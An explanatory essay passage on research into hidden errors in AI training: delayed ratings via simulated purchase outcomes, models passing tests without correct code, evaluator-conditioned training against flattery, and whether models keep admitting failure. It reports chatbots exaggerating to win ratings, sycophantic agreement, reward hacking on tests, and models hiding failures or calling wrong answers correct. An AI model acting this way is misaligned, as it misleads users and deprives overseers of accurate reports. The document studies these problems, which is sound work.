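### Rating after the consequences are known

Someone who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution may give the chatbot a high rating at once and regret the purchase later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delayed the rating until after the outcome, using simulations so that nobody had to buy anything. Training examples came from the following steps:

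1. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper who is choosing among three products.
2. The shopper buys one or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper wanted.
4. The shopper rates the advice in light of this outcome.

In ordinary RLHF, the shopper would give the rating before the third step and would have to guess how the purchase would turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Exaggerating no longer improves the rating when the outcome is simulated, because the simulator doesn't need access to the conversation.

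When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature and up to 1, depending on the price, if it had the feature. Buying nothing scored 0. The average score fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. With delayed ratings, both the shoppers' satisfaction and their purchases improved.

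A study with 200 people found a similar pattern for chatbots trained in the two ways. People were about equally satisfied at first, giving average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After they learned how their purchases had turned out, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

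These outcomes were unusually easy to simulate because the researchers had invented the products and had a table of their features. A simulator for a voyage through the Suez Canal would need the canal's correct length. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its predictions. But a simulator that consistently used 139 kilometres would still reward the wrong answer. An error also stays hidden if it causes trouble only after the simulation ends, or if the user never connects the trouble to the advice.

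### Changing the conditions of the test

Running a program is a quick way to see its consequences. In one of his tests, Rodriguez Dominguez used a reward model that had learned to judge the style of code. Given a working program and a broken one, it picked the working one 48.1% of the time, which is about chance. Running both programs on the benchmark's tests identifies the working one, because the benchmark defines a working program as one that passes them.

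However, a model trained to pass tests can learn to pass them without writing a correct program. This happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the result.

Filtering decoded sound can expose codec noise. A rough equivalent for chatbots would be to rewrite an answer in a flat tone before a rater sees it, so that confident wording can't hide a weak claim. This seems untested.

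Ebadian and colleagues did test a simpler change, swapping the order of the two research plans. Their results imply that Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in both orders for about 43% of the pairs, the flawed plan in both orders for about 11%, and different plans in the two orders for about 46%. When it was right in only one order, its explanation for the right choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it could detect many flaws that it overlooked in the other order. Asking in both orders exposes these unstable verdicts, but it doesn't expose the errors in the 11% of pairs where the model chose the flawed plan both times.

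### Telling the model about its raters

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then described a better evaluator when they used the model. They did not try to improve the ratings. The model is meant to learn to associate its bad behavior with bad evaluators, and to drop that behavior when the prompt describes a good one.

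They tested this on sums of one-digit numbers. The model saw a sum and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* measured how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt stated its level. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator that flattery could not sway.

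After training without these descriptions, the model wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time, almost the same as before training. This seems to be a share of all the problems, including those where the user was right. With the descriptions, the figure fell to an average of 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The 21.6% average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the description with three in which it kept agreeing with the user.

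The task was also easier than the problem of hidden errors. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model received a higher reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. Part of the training therefore rewarded honesty, and the description given to the model identified that part. If every rater misses an error, no part of the training rewards honesty about it. The method looks more promising when some raters know more than others, for example if one in ten knows the canal's length and developers can identify them.

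In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. When they labelled the slant during training and later asked for unbiased writing, the model's answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

### Getting the model to admit failure

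A model that detects its own failure could report it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models keep doing this after training that rewards only success. The models played Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target, and a program rather than a rater checked each answer. Most of the models had already learned to report failed attempts, and the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged these reports.

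The researchers trained the same small model 20 times. The share of puzzles it solved varied only from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures it admitted varied from 26% to 90%. On average it admitted 63% of its failures, not much less than the 68% before training. Training therefore made the admissions unreliable without consistently suppressing them. In another test, ten runs continued from the same point halfway through training and ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

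When a model did not admit a failure, it either said nothing or presented the wrong answer as correct. Across 19 runs, a larger model presented the wrong answer as correct in between 2% and 59% of its failures.

The same thing happened to a phrase that had nothing to do with failure. Feng and colleagues trained models that sometimes wrote "Thanks for the question", with no rule about when to do so. After further training, the phrase appeared in between 0% and 90% of answers. When the models had instead learned to use the phrase according to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly at the end. The wide variation without a rule fits the earlier point that, if there is no KL penalty, nothing prevents training from changing behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Some other model families did not show such large swings.

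A penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied only to failed attempts with a properly formatted answer, roughly halved the variation in the small model's admissions but also reduced the number of puzzles it solved. In the larger model, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

Developers could also reward models directly for admitting failure. This can work when a program can confirm that the attempt failed, but not if a model has completely stopped admitting failure, because there are then no admissions to reward. When errors are hidden, raters can't tell when a model should admit failure. Rewarding every admission would encourage the model to report failures that never happened, and penalizing admissions would encourage it to hide failures, as the agent did with its error messages. Developers might train models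 to admit failure on tasks that can be checked and hope that they also do so on other tasks.

The experiments could not show whether a model that did not report its failure had detected it. Reading the model's internal activity might help, but the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on misleading programs did little better than guessing. A model that has learned the wrong length for the Suez Canal cannot report the error, because it has not detected one.
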